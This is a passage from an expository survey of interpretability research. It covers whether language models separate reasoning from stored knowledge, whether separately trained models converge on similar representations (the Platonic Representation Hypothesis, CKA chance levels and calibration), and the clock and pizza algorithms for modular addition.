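While the model answers a question, the method changes each hidden state $h$ to $h+\alpha r$, where $r$ is the average hidden state for reasoning questions minus the average for memory questions. A positive $\alpha$ makes the state more like a typical one for reasoning questions, and a negative $\alpha$ makes it more like a typical one for memory questions. For example, if the reasoning average is (3, 1) and the memory average is (1, 1), then $r$ is (2, 0), and $\alpha=0.5$ moves a hidden state of (1, 4) to (2, 4).

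The intervention changed performance in the expected directions. Pushing Gemma 2 9B towards reasoning raised its score on the reasoning questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the broad exam MMLU, from 29.2 to 44.7 percent. The opposite push raised its score on the memory questions from 37.5 to 50.1 percent. These were the two largest effects, and the median gain across all 24 combinations of model and test was 2.2 percentage points. Hong and colleagues chose the sign of $\alpha$ to suit each kind of question and tuned its size on other examples.

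They also tested the models on GSM-Symbolic, which takes school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset and changes the numbers and other details. Pushing the models away from reasoning lowered their scores more on the altered problems than on the originals. The models may have memorised some of the original problems and so needed less reasoning to solve them.

It is less certain what the direction represents. Hong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label which MMLU-Pro questions counted as reasoning, and they assigned whole datasets of mathematics and factual questions to one group or the other. The direction could therefore reflect differences in subject or wording. But they report that the same direction separates the groups across subjects, answer formats and languages. They also found that programming tasks fall near the boundary, which makes sense if programming takes both recall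 and reasoning.

Nabi (2026) ran a test with tighter controls in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar lengths. In Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, a single direction separated the two groups with 99.75 percent accuracy, matching a probe that used all 1,024 numbers in the hidden state. But a classifier given only the words in each question reached 96 percent. Separating the questions is therefore poor evidence of a reasoning mechanism, because vocabulary alone separates them almost as well.

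Nabi then compared the model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. A single direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but it was a different direction. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees. So the direction that separates these questions may change with further training. Nabi used a public version and did not train it, so something other than reinforcement learning may have contributed to the change. Nabi also did not intervene on either direction, so the study does not show whether the model uses them.

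In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made an even smaller change to a model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by reinforcement learning but adjusted only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model reached 91 percent. The paper's text gives its starting score as 76 percent, which would be a gain of 15 points. However, the main results table lists 88.2 percent for the model before this training and 76.0 percent for a smaller model, so the real gain may be only about three points.

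The results on harder problems are more convincing. After training on difficult mathematics, again with 13 adjustable numbers, the model's average on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2 percent, so adjusting 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of the improvement from full training.

It is tempting to conclude that reasoning is a small, separate module that 13 numbers can turn on. But the method, TinyLoRA, doesn't add a module. It changes a table of existing weights $W$ to

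$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top},$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ itself and the $P_i$ are fixed random tables. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, and many weight tables can share them. Each of the 13 numbers is therefore more like a dial that alters a great many weights at once.

Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each hold 208 bits, far too little for a general method of solving mathematical problems, so the method must already be in the other weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the necessary knowledge and changed only its style, perhaps by learning to write longer solutions. This would also explain why reinforcement learning beat imitation of worked solutions, which reached only 83 percent on GSM8K with the same 13 numbers. Imitation makes the model learn the wording of each solution, while reinforcement learning uses only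 whether the answer is right.

A small change that switches a model's behavior doesn't have to act on a separate module. Changing one of the late adder's output weights switches it from adding to subtracting, but both functions use the same hidden layer, and zeroing the second neuron ruins both. Likewise, a direction or a tiny update that improves reasoning could change how a model uses components that recall also needs. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results don't show what the update did to factual recall.

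How well the switch works also depends on the model's earlier training. Qwen models responded to far smaller updates than Llama models did, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five adjustable numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's training data may have included similar problems. If so, part of what the switch turns on could be memory.

### The same problems with invented names

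Another kind of test changes the problems instead of the model. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) uses two collections of more than 6,000 documents each, with the same facts and sentence structures but different names. One describes the real world. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so that facts stored under the real names don't help a model.

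The names change consistently. One question about the real world is "Who is the city where Ryan Reynolds was born named after?" The answer is George Vancouver, because Reynolds was born in Vancouver. In the invented world, Derek Veylan was born in Metronis, which is named after Altheon Metronis. Both questions need the same two steps, but a model can answer only the real one from memory.

Gu and colleagues call the difference in performance the *knowledge advantage*:

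$$\mathrm{KA}=P_{\text{real}}-P_{\text{invented}}.$$

Suppose a model without documents answers 30 percent of the real questions and none of the invented ones. When it can look things up, it answers 70 percent of the real questions and 55 percent of the invented ones, so the gap due to its knowledge falls from 30 points to 15. If stored facts only provided information that the documents could provide equally well, the right documents should bring the gap close to zero.

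In the experiments, access to documents narrowed the gap in some cases but did not close it, both on questions that take several steps and on a task in which the model had to navigate between pages by following links. So stored knowledge remained useful even when the model could read the same facts.

Some of this gap could come from searching rather than reasoning. A model that already knows where Reynolds was born can search for Vancouver straight away, and it can fall back on memory if the search fails. With the invented names, it has to find every link in the chain. The comparison would isolate reasoning better if every model received exactly the passages it needed.

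Gu and colleagues also had to decide what counts as knowledge. They changed proper names and dates but deliberately kept general knowledge, such as arithmetic, physical laws and the fact that hospitals have doctors. By this standard, knowing that ice cream melts counts as part of reasoning. The choice is sensible because hardly any problem could be understood without such knowledge. But it means that good performance in the invented world wouldn't show that a model can reason without stored facts.

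### Attempts to build a core

*Digital Metabolism* (2026) describes an attempt to create the "pure neural logic core" of its subtitle. The method starts with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small, already trained model, and trains it to forget which countries certain cities belong to. The training aims to stop a probe at layer 20 from recovering these facts from the hidden states. It also requires the model to answer correctly when the prompt contains the relevant fact, and adds a penalty meant to keep the model's output close to the original's.

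Training against a probe is a more demanding way to make a model forget a fact than lowering the probability of the right answer, because a model could learn to give that answer a low probability while the fact stays in its hidden states. One control model is trained to use facts from the prompt but not to forget, and another is trained to avoid the answers but not to use facts from the prompt. Together, these controls could show whether either half of the procedure is enough alone.

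The experiment covers only 15 city-country pairs, so even complete success would leave the model with nearly all its other facts. Copying a country's name from the prompt also takes very little reasoning, so a stronger test would need multi-step problems. Jiang found that ablation can miss a second copy of a fact, so a failed probe at one layer wouldn't prove that the fact was gone. A new probe at other layers would be a better check.

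The alternative is to limit what a model learns in the first place. HRM-Text, for example, was trained on 40 billion unique tokens, about 1/375 of the 15 trillion used for Llama 3. But less text contains fewer examples of reasoning as well as fewer facts, so using less text can't by itself separate knowledge from reasoning. A better comparison would use two training sets of the same size, with the same kinds of problems but different numbers of facts about the world.

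The existing results support the view that knowledge and reasoning are partly separable. Some weights matter much more for reciting text and recalling rare facts than for solving ordering puzzles, and a model can often use a fact from its prompt after losing the ability to recall it. But although OLMo-2 could still do logic after the edit, it also kept about three quarters or more of its closed-book accuracy. The ablation and steering experiments all used language models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and none produced a model that could still reason after losing nearly all its facts.

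## Whether models trained separately come to represent things alike

Researchers can look for convergence in whole models, including the facts they have learned, by comparing the hidden states of models that different groups trained on different data. Much of this work tests or disputes one proposal, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

Huh and colleagues argued for the Platonic representation hypothesis in a 2024 position paper. They expect networks to converge on a shared model of reality even when they learn from different data, for different purposes, or from images in one case and text in another. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same scene. If a vision model and a language model both infer the underlying scene, their representations should end up alike.

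### The original test and its three explanations

In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues fed 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They then used the mutual nearest neighbours score, with $k=10$, to compare each picture's neighbours in the vision model with its caption's neighbours in the language model.

The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. Better vision models also matched language models more closely. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could solve many visual tasks had similar representations, while those of the weaker models varied more.

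Language models whose representations were more similar to a vision model's also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. This result bears most directly on reasoning, but it doesn't show that the models reason alike. Larger models may be better both at mathematics and at representing captions in a way that matches the vision model, without either ability depending on the other.

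Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Each task rules out some representations. A model that only has to tell animals from vehicles can treat a dog and a whale alike, but a model that must also say which of them lives in water can't. As the tasks multiply, fewer representations work for all of them.
- **Large capacity.** Two small models may both be unable to express the best representation and settle for different substitutes. Larger models are more likely to have the best one within reach.
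- **A bias towards simplicity.** Many solutions may fit the data, but training tends to find simple ones, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger models.

Capacity alone can't produce convergence, because a larger model can also express more alternative solutions. For example, the network whose hidden states traced an elephant solved its task perfectly. Something else, such as the bias towards simplicity, has to select among the solutions. All three causes could also apply to methods of reasoning, but the experiments compared only representations.

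The dispute about the hypothesis is partly about which inputs to compare. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, says that science should look for what models have in common, because similarities explain more than differences. Alexei Efros, who advised three of the paper's four authors, thinks they are wrong. He points out that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design. Much of what people see is hard to put into words, he says, which is why they visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogues.

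### The score that unrelated models would get

A similarity score means little until we know its chance level, which can be surprisingly high for CKA. Suppose two unrelated models each turn $n$ inputs into hidden states of $d$ random numbers, all independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA is the cosine between the two models' $n \times n$ tables of dot products.

Each diagonal entry is the dot product of a hidden state with itself, which is a sum of $d$ squares and comes to about $d$. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of $d$ products of independent numbers. These are as often negative as positive, so they largely cancel, and the sum has a typical size of $\sqrt d$.

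To find the cosine, multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the results. The $n$ diagonal entries contribute about $nd^2$. The other entries contribute almost nothing, because their signs in one table are unrelated to their signs in the other. The squared length of each table is about $nd^2+n^2d$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 200 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, the diagonal entries of each model's similarity matrix are about 4,096 and the others about 64. The chance level is 4,096/4,296, or about 0.95. All the two models share is that each input resembles itself far more than it resembles any other. With 40,000 inputs, the chance level would fall to 0.09.

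Real hidden states have a lower chance level than this because their numbers are correlated, and most of the variation lies along relatively few directions. If the variances along the independent directions are $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ in both models, the same calculation gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d_{\text{eff}}}{n+d_{\text{eff}}},\qquad d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

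$d_{\text{eff}}$ is the *effective dimension*, which equals $d$ when all the variances are equal. If one direction has variance 9 and nine others have variance 1, it is $18^2/90=3.6$. Hidden states with 4,096 numbers but an effective dimension of 50 would have a chance level of 0.2 on 200 inputs, instead of the 0.95 they would have if all the variances were equal.

Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower chance level, which doesn't depend on the width of the models. Each input has $n-1$ possible neighbours. If the models are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours in one model has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among its $k$ nearest in the other, so the expected score is also $k/(n-1)$. For the Wikipedia experiment, this is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01.

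### What calibration removes

Chance levels matter for the hypothesis because they can rise with model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed two ways this happens. Wider models have more dimensions, which raises the chance level of CKA and similar measures. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the highest score is likely to be higher for the deeper models by chance alone.

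Better models are usually wider and deeper, so similarity could appear to grow with ability even if the models had nothing in common. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they find the score $\tau$ that unrelated items exceed only about 5 percent of the time. The calibrated score is

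$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5, and 0 if $\tau$ is 0.6 or more.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of data as the original test. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They also tried a version of CKA that depends mainly on the distances between close items, and found no alignment after calibration.

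The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, holds that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on how near they are or on the overall layout. It is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because two models with the same overall layout must also have the same neighbours, but models with the same neighbours can have different layouts.

The calibration may also remove some real agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the chance level of the best score across layers grows with effective dimension, so calibration can lower larger models' scores more. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from properties of each model on its own. When they compared models at a fixed layer, either halfway through or at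 the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

### Neighbours in a larger collection

Even after calibration, it is unclear how much agreement a neighbour score represents. Koepke and colleagues, who include Efros, repeated the original test with the same 1,024 items as starting points but up to 15 million more as possible neighbours. The table gives the results for DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model with three billion parameters.

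| Neighbours compared | Score, 1,024 items | Chance level | Score, 15 million items | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00000007 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |

In the small collection, the models shared an average of 1.35 of each item's ten neighbours. In the large one, they shared about one neighbour for every twelve items. That was still thousands of times more than chance, but Koepke and colleagues argue that beating chance isn't enough to show that the models share a representation, because two models that did would agree however many items there were.

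An invented example shows how agreement can shrink like this. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures, ten of each of 100 kinds of thing. Two models agree perfectly about the kinds but order the pictures within a kind in unrelated ways. With $k=9$, both models pick the nine other pictures of the same kind, and the score is 1. If the collection grows to a million, with 10,000 of each kind, each model picks nine pictures from the 9,999 others of the same kind, and the score falls to about 0.0009. If $k$ then grows to 9,999, the score returns to 1.

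The real models behaved similarly. When Koepke and colleagues set $k$ to 1 percent of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. In a collection of a million items, better language models no longer matched vision models more closely at $k=10$, but they did when $k$ was 1 percent of the items.

This changes the meaning of the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues still found after calibration. With 1,024 items, ten neighbours are about 1 percent of the collection, so that agreement is about broad categories. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have only a few other vehicles near it in either model. In a large one, the nearest picture may show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption may describe a car of the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that both the local agreement that survived calibration and the global agreement that disappeared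 reflect the same coarse overlap.

Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to scale, since the ten nearest neighbours cover shorter distances in a larger collection. The coarse agreement could therefore be real, but there may also be disagreement over detail, because pairs of models that worked with the same kind of input kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections. Longer captions narrowed the gap between vision and language at first, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, before the gap closed.

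The link between a language model's ability and its similarity to the vision model DINOv2 has weakened too. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, under the original conditions. When they measured ability with four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the old trend predicted the recent models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than those models' average similarity would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction.

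The evidence of agreement is much stronger for separately trained language models. Koepke and colleagues gave six of them long descriptions of pictures and compared how the models ranked the similarity of descriptions within a single category. The rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. So the collapse is a problem for the claim that vision and language models converge, but not for the claim that language models represent text alike.

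### Links without lengths

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbours at a local scale and distances at a global scale, so their results could reflect either the difference in scale or the difference between neighbours and distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate these with a global measure that ignores distances. They connect all the items in a model with the shortest possible set of links, called a *minimum spanning tree*, and calculate the share of links that two models have in common. For the rectangle with corners P, Q, R and S, the tree consists of the two short sides and one long side.

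The shared links survived calibration and generally increased with the models' ability. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely its relative lengths in the two models, $D_X$ and $D_Y$, agree:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log D_X-\log D_Y\rvert}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ sets the tolerance. For lengths of 0.5 and 0.6, the weight is 0.83 when $\tau=1$ but almost zero when $\tau=0.01$. As the tolerance shrank, the scores fell and the trend flattened for both neighbours and trees. You et al. conclude that models share relations more than distances, at both scales. But at $\tau=0.01$, a mismatch of only 1 percent reduces the weight to 0.37, so low scores there don't rule out broadly similar distances.

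The tree score also depends largely on local structure, because every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, as the two short sides of the rectangle illustrate. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 percent of the links that vision and language models shared, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score for $k=1$. The remaining shared links were more common than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that these links increase with model size.

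### Models that each learned one language

Models trained on the same web pages might represent things alike because of the pages rather than the world they describe. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) reduced this overlap in training text by comparing models each trained on a single language. They used Goldfish, a family of small models with the same design but separate vocabularies and training texts. An audit found at most 0.1 percent English in the non-English texts used for the main analysis.

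Zhou and colleagues fed translated sentences to models of nine languages, which gave 36 language pairs. At the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 for sentences matched with their translations. It averaged 0.17 for shuffled sentences, a chance level measured on real hidden states and far below the 0.95 of the random example. The choice of layer can't have inflated the result, because they didn't search for the best one. But a sentence and its translation share more than meaning, such as names, numerals and approximate length. CKA was lower for individual words matched with their translations, at 0.38 against a chance level of 0.03.

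Models of languages with similar syntax tended to agree more, and agreement rose as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The main findings also held for five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, so the shared Goldfish design can't fully explain them.

Zhou and colleagues then used translated sentences to fit a rotation from one model's hidden states to another's. They found that the rotation matched translations better than more flexible transformations did, although the flexible ones reproduced individual hidden states more accurately.

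The researchers also tested whether one model could use a rotated hidden state from the other. For example, the English model might be completing a sentence about the capital of France while the German model completes one about the capital of Italy. The researchers take the English model's hidden state, rotate it and insert it into the German model. They report that in most cases this flipped the German model's prediction to the English model's answer, but their success rate counts any rise in the probability of that answer, which is an easier standard than a changed prediction. Even so, the test shows that the German model can use information from a model trained entirely separately, so the two models' hidden states are not just arranged alike.

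### Why a shared world might produce shared layers

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this kind of agreement in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*. They built artificial languages in which every sentence starts as a single abstract symbol. In each round, rules replace every symbol with two that are more concrete, so four rounds produce a sentence of 16 tokens. Two languages share the rules for the earlier, more abstract rounds but have different rules and symbols in the later ones. A sentence and its translation therefore have the same abstract structure but no tokens in common.

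The best algorithm for predicting the next token in such a language is *belief propagation*. It works upwards from the tokens seen so far to estimate the hidden symbols, then downwards from those symbols to predict the next token. If a network carries out these steps in successive layers, its early and late layers deal with one language, and its middle layers represent the symbols that the languages share. A network's representations of a sentence and its translation should therefore be most similar in the middle layers.

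Transformers trained on the artificial languages showed this peak, including when a separate network learned each language. The hidden states were more similar when the languages shared more levels. The natural-language model OLMo-3-7B had a similar profile on English and Polish sentences.

Doshi and colleagues distinguish this similarity from *alignment*, in which the same direction in the hidden space carries the same information in both languages. Two languages can have matching neighbours inside one network without being aligned. In the experiments, alignment appeared only when the network had been trained on enough sentences that mixed the languages.

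The theory shows how a hidden structure common to several languages could lead separate networks to similar representations. It assumes that the languages have this structure in common, so it can't show that real languages do. Networks with similar representations also may not share an algorithm. In the same experiments, the transformers' hidden states matched either belief propagation or a shortcut that replaces the whole downward pass with one final step, depending on the amount of training data and the share of mixed sentences.

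### Moving a word from one model to another

Two models might have matching hidden states but use them differently in later layers. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, therefore compared how changes to the hidden states affect the output. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, finds the direction in a model's hidden space that most increases the model's tendency to produce a given word.

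A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry records how much one number in the final hidden state changes when one number in an earlier hidden state changes slightly. Averaging these tables over many texts gives a table $J_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. If $u_t$ is the list of weights that turns the final hidden state into a score for the word $t$, then the word's vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_t=J_\ell^{\top}u_t.$$

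Adding a small amount of $v_t$ to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ raises the score of $t$, now or later in the text. It also affects the scores of other words, and the angles between the words' vectors predict these effects. For example, adding the vector for "dog" should raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor".

Two models can compute the same function with different angles between their vectors. Suppose the late adder and the early adder both have a second output, $x_1-x_2$. In the late adder, the vectors for the sum and the difference are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are at right angles. In the early adder, they are $(1,0)$ and $(1,-2)$, at an angle of about 63 degrees. The angles differ, so no rotation turns one pair into the other. If the angles in language models differed as much as they do in the two adders, no rotation would match one model's vectors to another's.

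Murphy and Brostow compared how 23 language models from five families represent 1,456 words. They measured similarity with a version of centered kernel alignment (CKA) that corrects for the inflated diagonal of the similarity matrices, so unrelated representations score close to zero. In late layers, the average similarity between models from different families was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. Much of this similarity comes from the output weights, since the output vectors $u_t$ alone gave 0.64. Similarity rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

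They next fitted a rotation between two models' vectors on 6,000 words and applied it to the vectors for 300 other words. The side effects of the rotated vectors correlated at 0.72 to 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vectors. The best linear transformation, which could also stretch the space, did only slightly better, at 0.78 to 0.85.

A rotation also worked between language and vision. The researchers took the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" from a language model trained only on text, and rotated it. They then showed Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, an image with a dog in each half, and added the rotated vector to the model's representation of one half. Across four language models and many such pairs of objects, in 92 percent of tests Qwen3-VL reported the new object only in the altered half.

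Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures paired with text, which could explain why the transfer worked. For a stricter test, Murphy and Brostow used 19 image classifiers trained without text. Vectors from language models still raised the score of the intended category, multiplying its odds by about 20. But on a logarithmic scale, the effect was only 23 percent as large as that of the classifier's own vector, and 20 percent in the opposite direction. About two thirds of the rise also went to closely related categories, which suggests that broad categories transfer better than particular ones. And although the classifiers were trained without text, people had chosen their thousand categories. Vision models whose outputs had no such categories or other link to meaning showed no comparable agreement.

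A rotation may be enough partly because of the models' design. These models rescale each hidden state to a standard size before a layer reads it, and Murphy and Brostow prove that this rescaling rules out the kind of distortion that separates the two adders. That fixes the angles within each model, but it doesn't explain why different models have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the models learn the same relations among concepts from the same world, and leave this conjecture for others to test.

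The Jacobian lens comes closer to comparing what models do than applying CKA to hidden states alone. But the lens averages over many texts and measures only the overall effect of a small change, so two models with the same word vectors could still reach an answer through different steps.

### What the models agree about

Finding similar hidden states in two models doesn't establish what those states represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with an old puzzle from the philosophy of mind. If a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light, we can't determine from correlation alone whether the state means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". Finding the same state in two models wouldn't settle which meaning is correct. Landau and Keren argue that we would have to find out how the rest of the model uses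 the state. Until then, the evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

Some of those structures may come from which words tend to occur together in text. Cardenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared words related by topic with true synonyms that look different. The related words clustered robustly in three of the four models, but the synonyms did so in only one, as one would expect if the models had mainly learned which words occur together. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also points out that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

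These studies mostly measure how far models agree about what the world contains. Their inputs are captioned pictures, translated sentences and the names of animals and objects. When Zhou and colleagues moved a hidden state from an English model to a German one, it carried over the name of a capital city. That is knowledge in the sense used here, and the strong hypothesis is about what remains when such knowledge is removed.

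Removing facts about the world would also remove the main reason to expect agreement. Isola argues that vision and language models align because both learn from data that reflect the same world, which gives no reason to expect what remains to match without those facts. The need to solve many tasks and a preference for simple solutions might still favour one way of reasoning, but that needs separate evidence. Two models can agree that elephants are more like dogs than like wardrobes and still use different steps to work out that Bo the dax is heavier than Mip the wug.

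## Whether models trained separately learn the same algorithm

Researchers can compare the steps two models take only if they know what those steps are, and nobody fully knows this for large language models. Much of the work on shared algorithms therefore uses small networks that learn a single task. The most common task is *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock, with counting starting again from zero when it reaches a number $n$, called the modulus. If the modulus is 7, then 4 + 5 = 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7.

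### Adding by rotation

A network could memorise the answer for every pair of numbers. But networks that also get the right answer for pairs they never saw in training usually add by rotation, which takes three steps:

1. Place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi fa/n$, where $f$ is a whole number called the frequency.
2. Add the angles of the two inputs, $a$ and $b$.
3. Score each possible answer $c$ by how close its own angle is to the total:

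$$s_f(c)=\cos\frac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{n}.$$

On the seven-hour clock with frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 4 is at 205.7 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. They add up to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9, the position of 2. With frequency 3, each step is 154.3 degrees, so 4 is at 257.1 degrees and 5 is at 51.4. They add up to 308.6 degrees, which is again the position of 2.

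| Answer | Score, frequency 1 | Score, frequency 3 | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |

The right answer, 2, scores highest at both frequencies, but the runners-up are 1 and 3 at frequency 1, and 0 and 4 at frequency 3. Using both frequencies therefore widens the *margin*, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one, to about 1.60. Frequency 1 alone at double strength gives a margin of about 0.75.

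Two training runs could produce models that both add perfectly by rotation but use different frequencies. Asking whether those models learned the same algorithm is a small version of asking whether AI models converge on one form of reasoning.

### The clock and the pizza

Neel Nanda and colleagues identified the rotation method in 2023 by reverse-engineering small transformers, according to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). The transformers used between three and eight frequencies, and ablations supported the account. Other researchers later named the method the "clock".

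Bilal Chughtai and colleagues soon proposed that networks use a version of this method for a family of tasks, such as working out the result of shuffling a list twice. A network would turn each shuffle into a matrix, just as it turns each number on a clock into a rotation, and then multiply the matrices. But in 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found a different mechanism, which sorts the shuffles into groups of related ones.

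The clock also acquired a rival within modular addition. Adding two angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires multiplication, because

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

and multiplying two inputs together is awkward for a network built mainly from sums and simple functions. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues described a method that avoids this. It places both numbers on the circle, finds the midpoint between them and doubles the midpoint's angle. For 4 and 5 with frequency 1, the midpoint is at 231.4 degrees. Doubling this gives 462.9 degrees, so the answer is again 2. The midpoint lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza, which gave the method its name.

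The midpoint is close to the centre if the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. This affects the scores, which *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives as

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi f(a-b)}{n}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{n}.$$

The clock's scores lack the first factor. With frequency 1, this factor is 0.90 for 4 + 5 but only 0.22 for 1 + 4. The pizza therefore gets both sums right, but with a much smaller margin for 1 + 4. With frequency 3, the factor is 0.22 for 4 + 5 and 0.62 for 1 + 4, so a network that uses both frequencies can answer both sums with a good margin.

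The algorithm a network seemed to learn depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm in transformers with fixed attention and the Clock algorithm in those that could learn where to attend. Some networks appeared to contain both. If such similar networks learned different algorithms for a task as simple as modular addition, it seemed unlikely that large models would converge.

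McCracken and colleagues reply that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. They call this algorithm the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. On a six-hour clock, for example, only 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2 and a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. A seven-hour clock has no such remainders because 7 is prime, but frequencies can narrow down the number in a similar way. In the table above, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 3 gives positive scores to 0, 2 and 4, so only 2 gets a positive score from both.

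The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose that it uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random, and that the right answer must beat every wrong one by more than $\delta m$. The probability of success is at least $\rho$ if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

With $\delta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, five frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 and nine for a modulus of 5,900. McCracken and colleagues found this slow, logarithmic growth in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention. But networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable first step for placing the numbers learned nearly every available frequency, about $n/2$ of them. Adding a layer or a trainable first step reduced the count to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

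Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the supposed clocks were really pizzas. They examined the neurons for one frequency together instead of one at a time, including in networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Writing $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ for the angles of the two inputs, they found that the first layer of both kinds of network computes the two numbers

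$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b).$$

These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, and across all pairs of inputs they fill a disc. In hundreds more networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

A third design did differ. It receives the two inputs side by side instead of added together, and its first layer keeps four numbers,

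$$(\cos\theta_a,\ \sin\theta_a,\ \cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_b),$$

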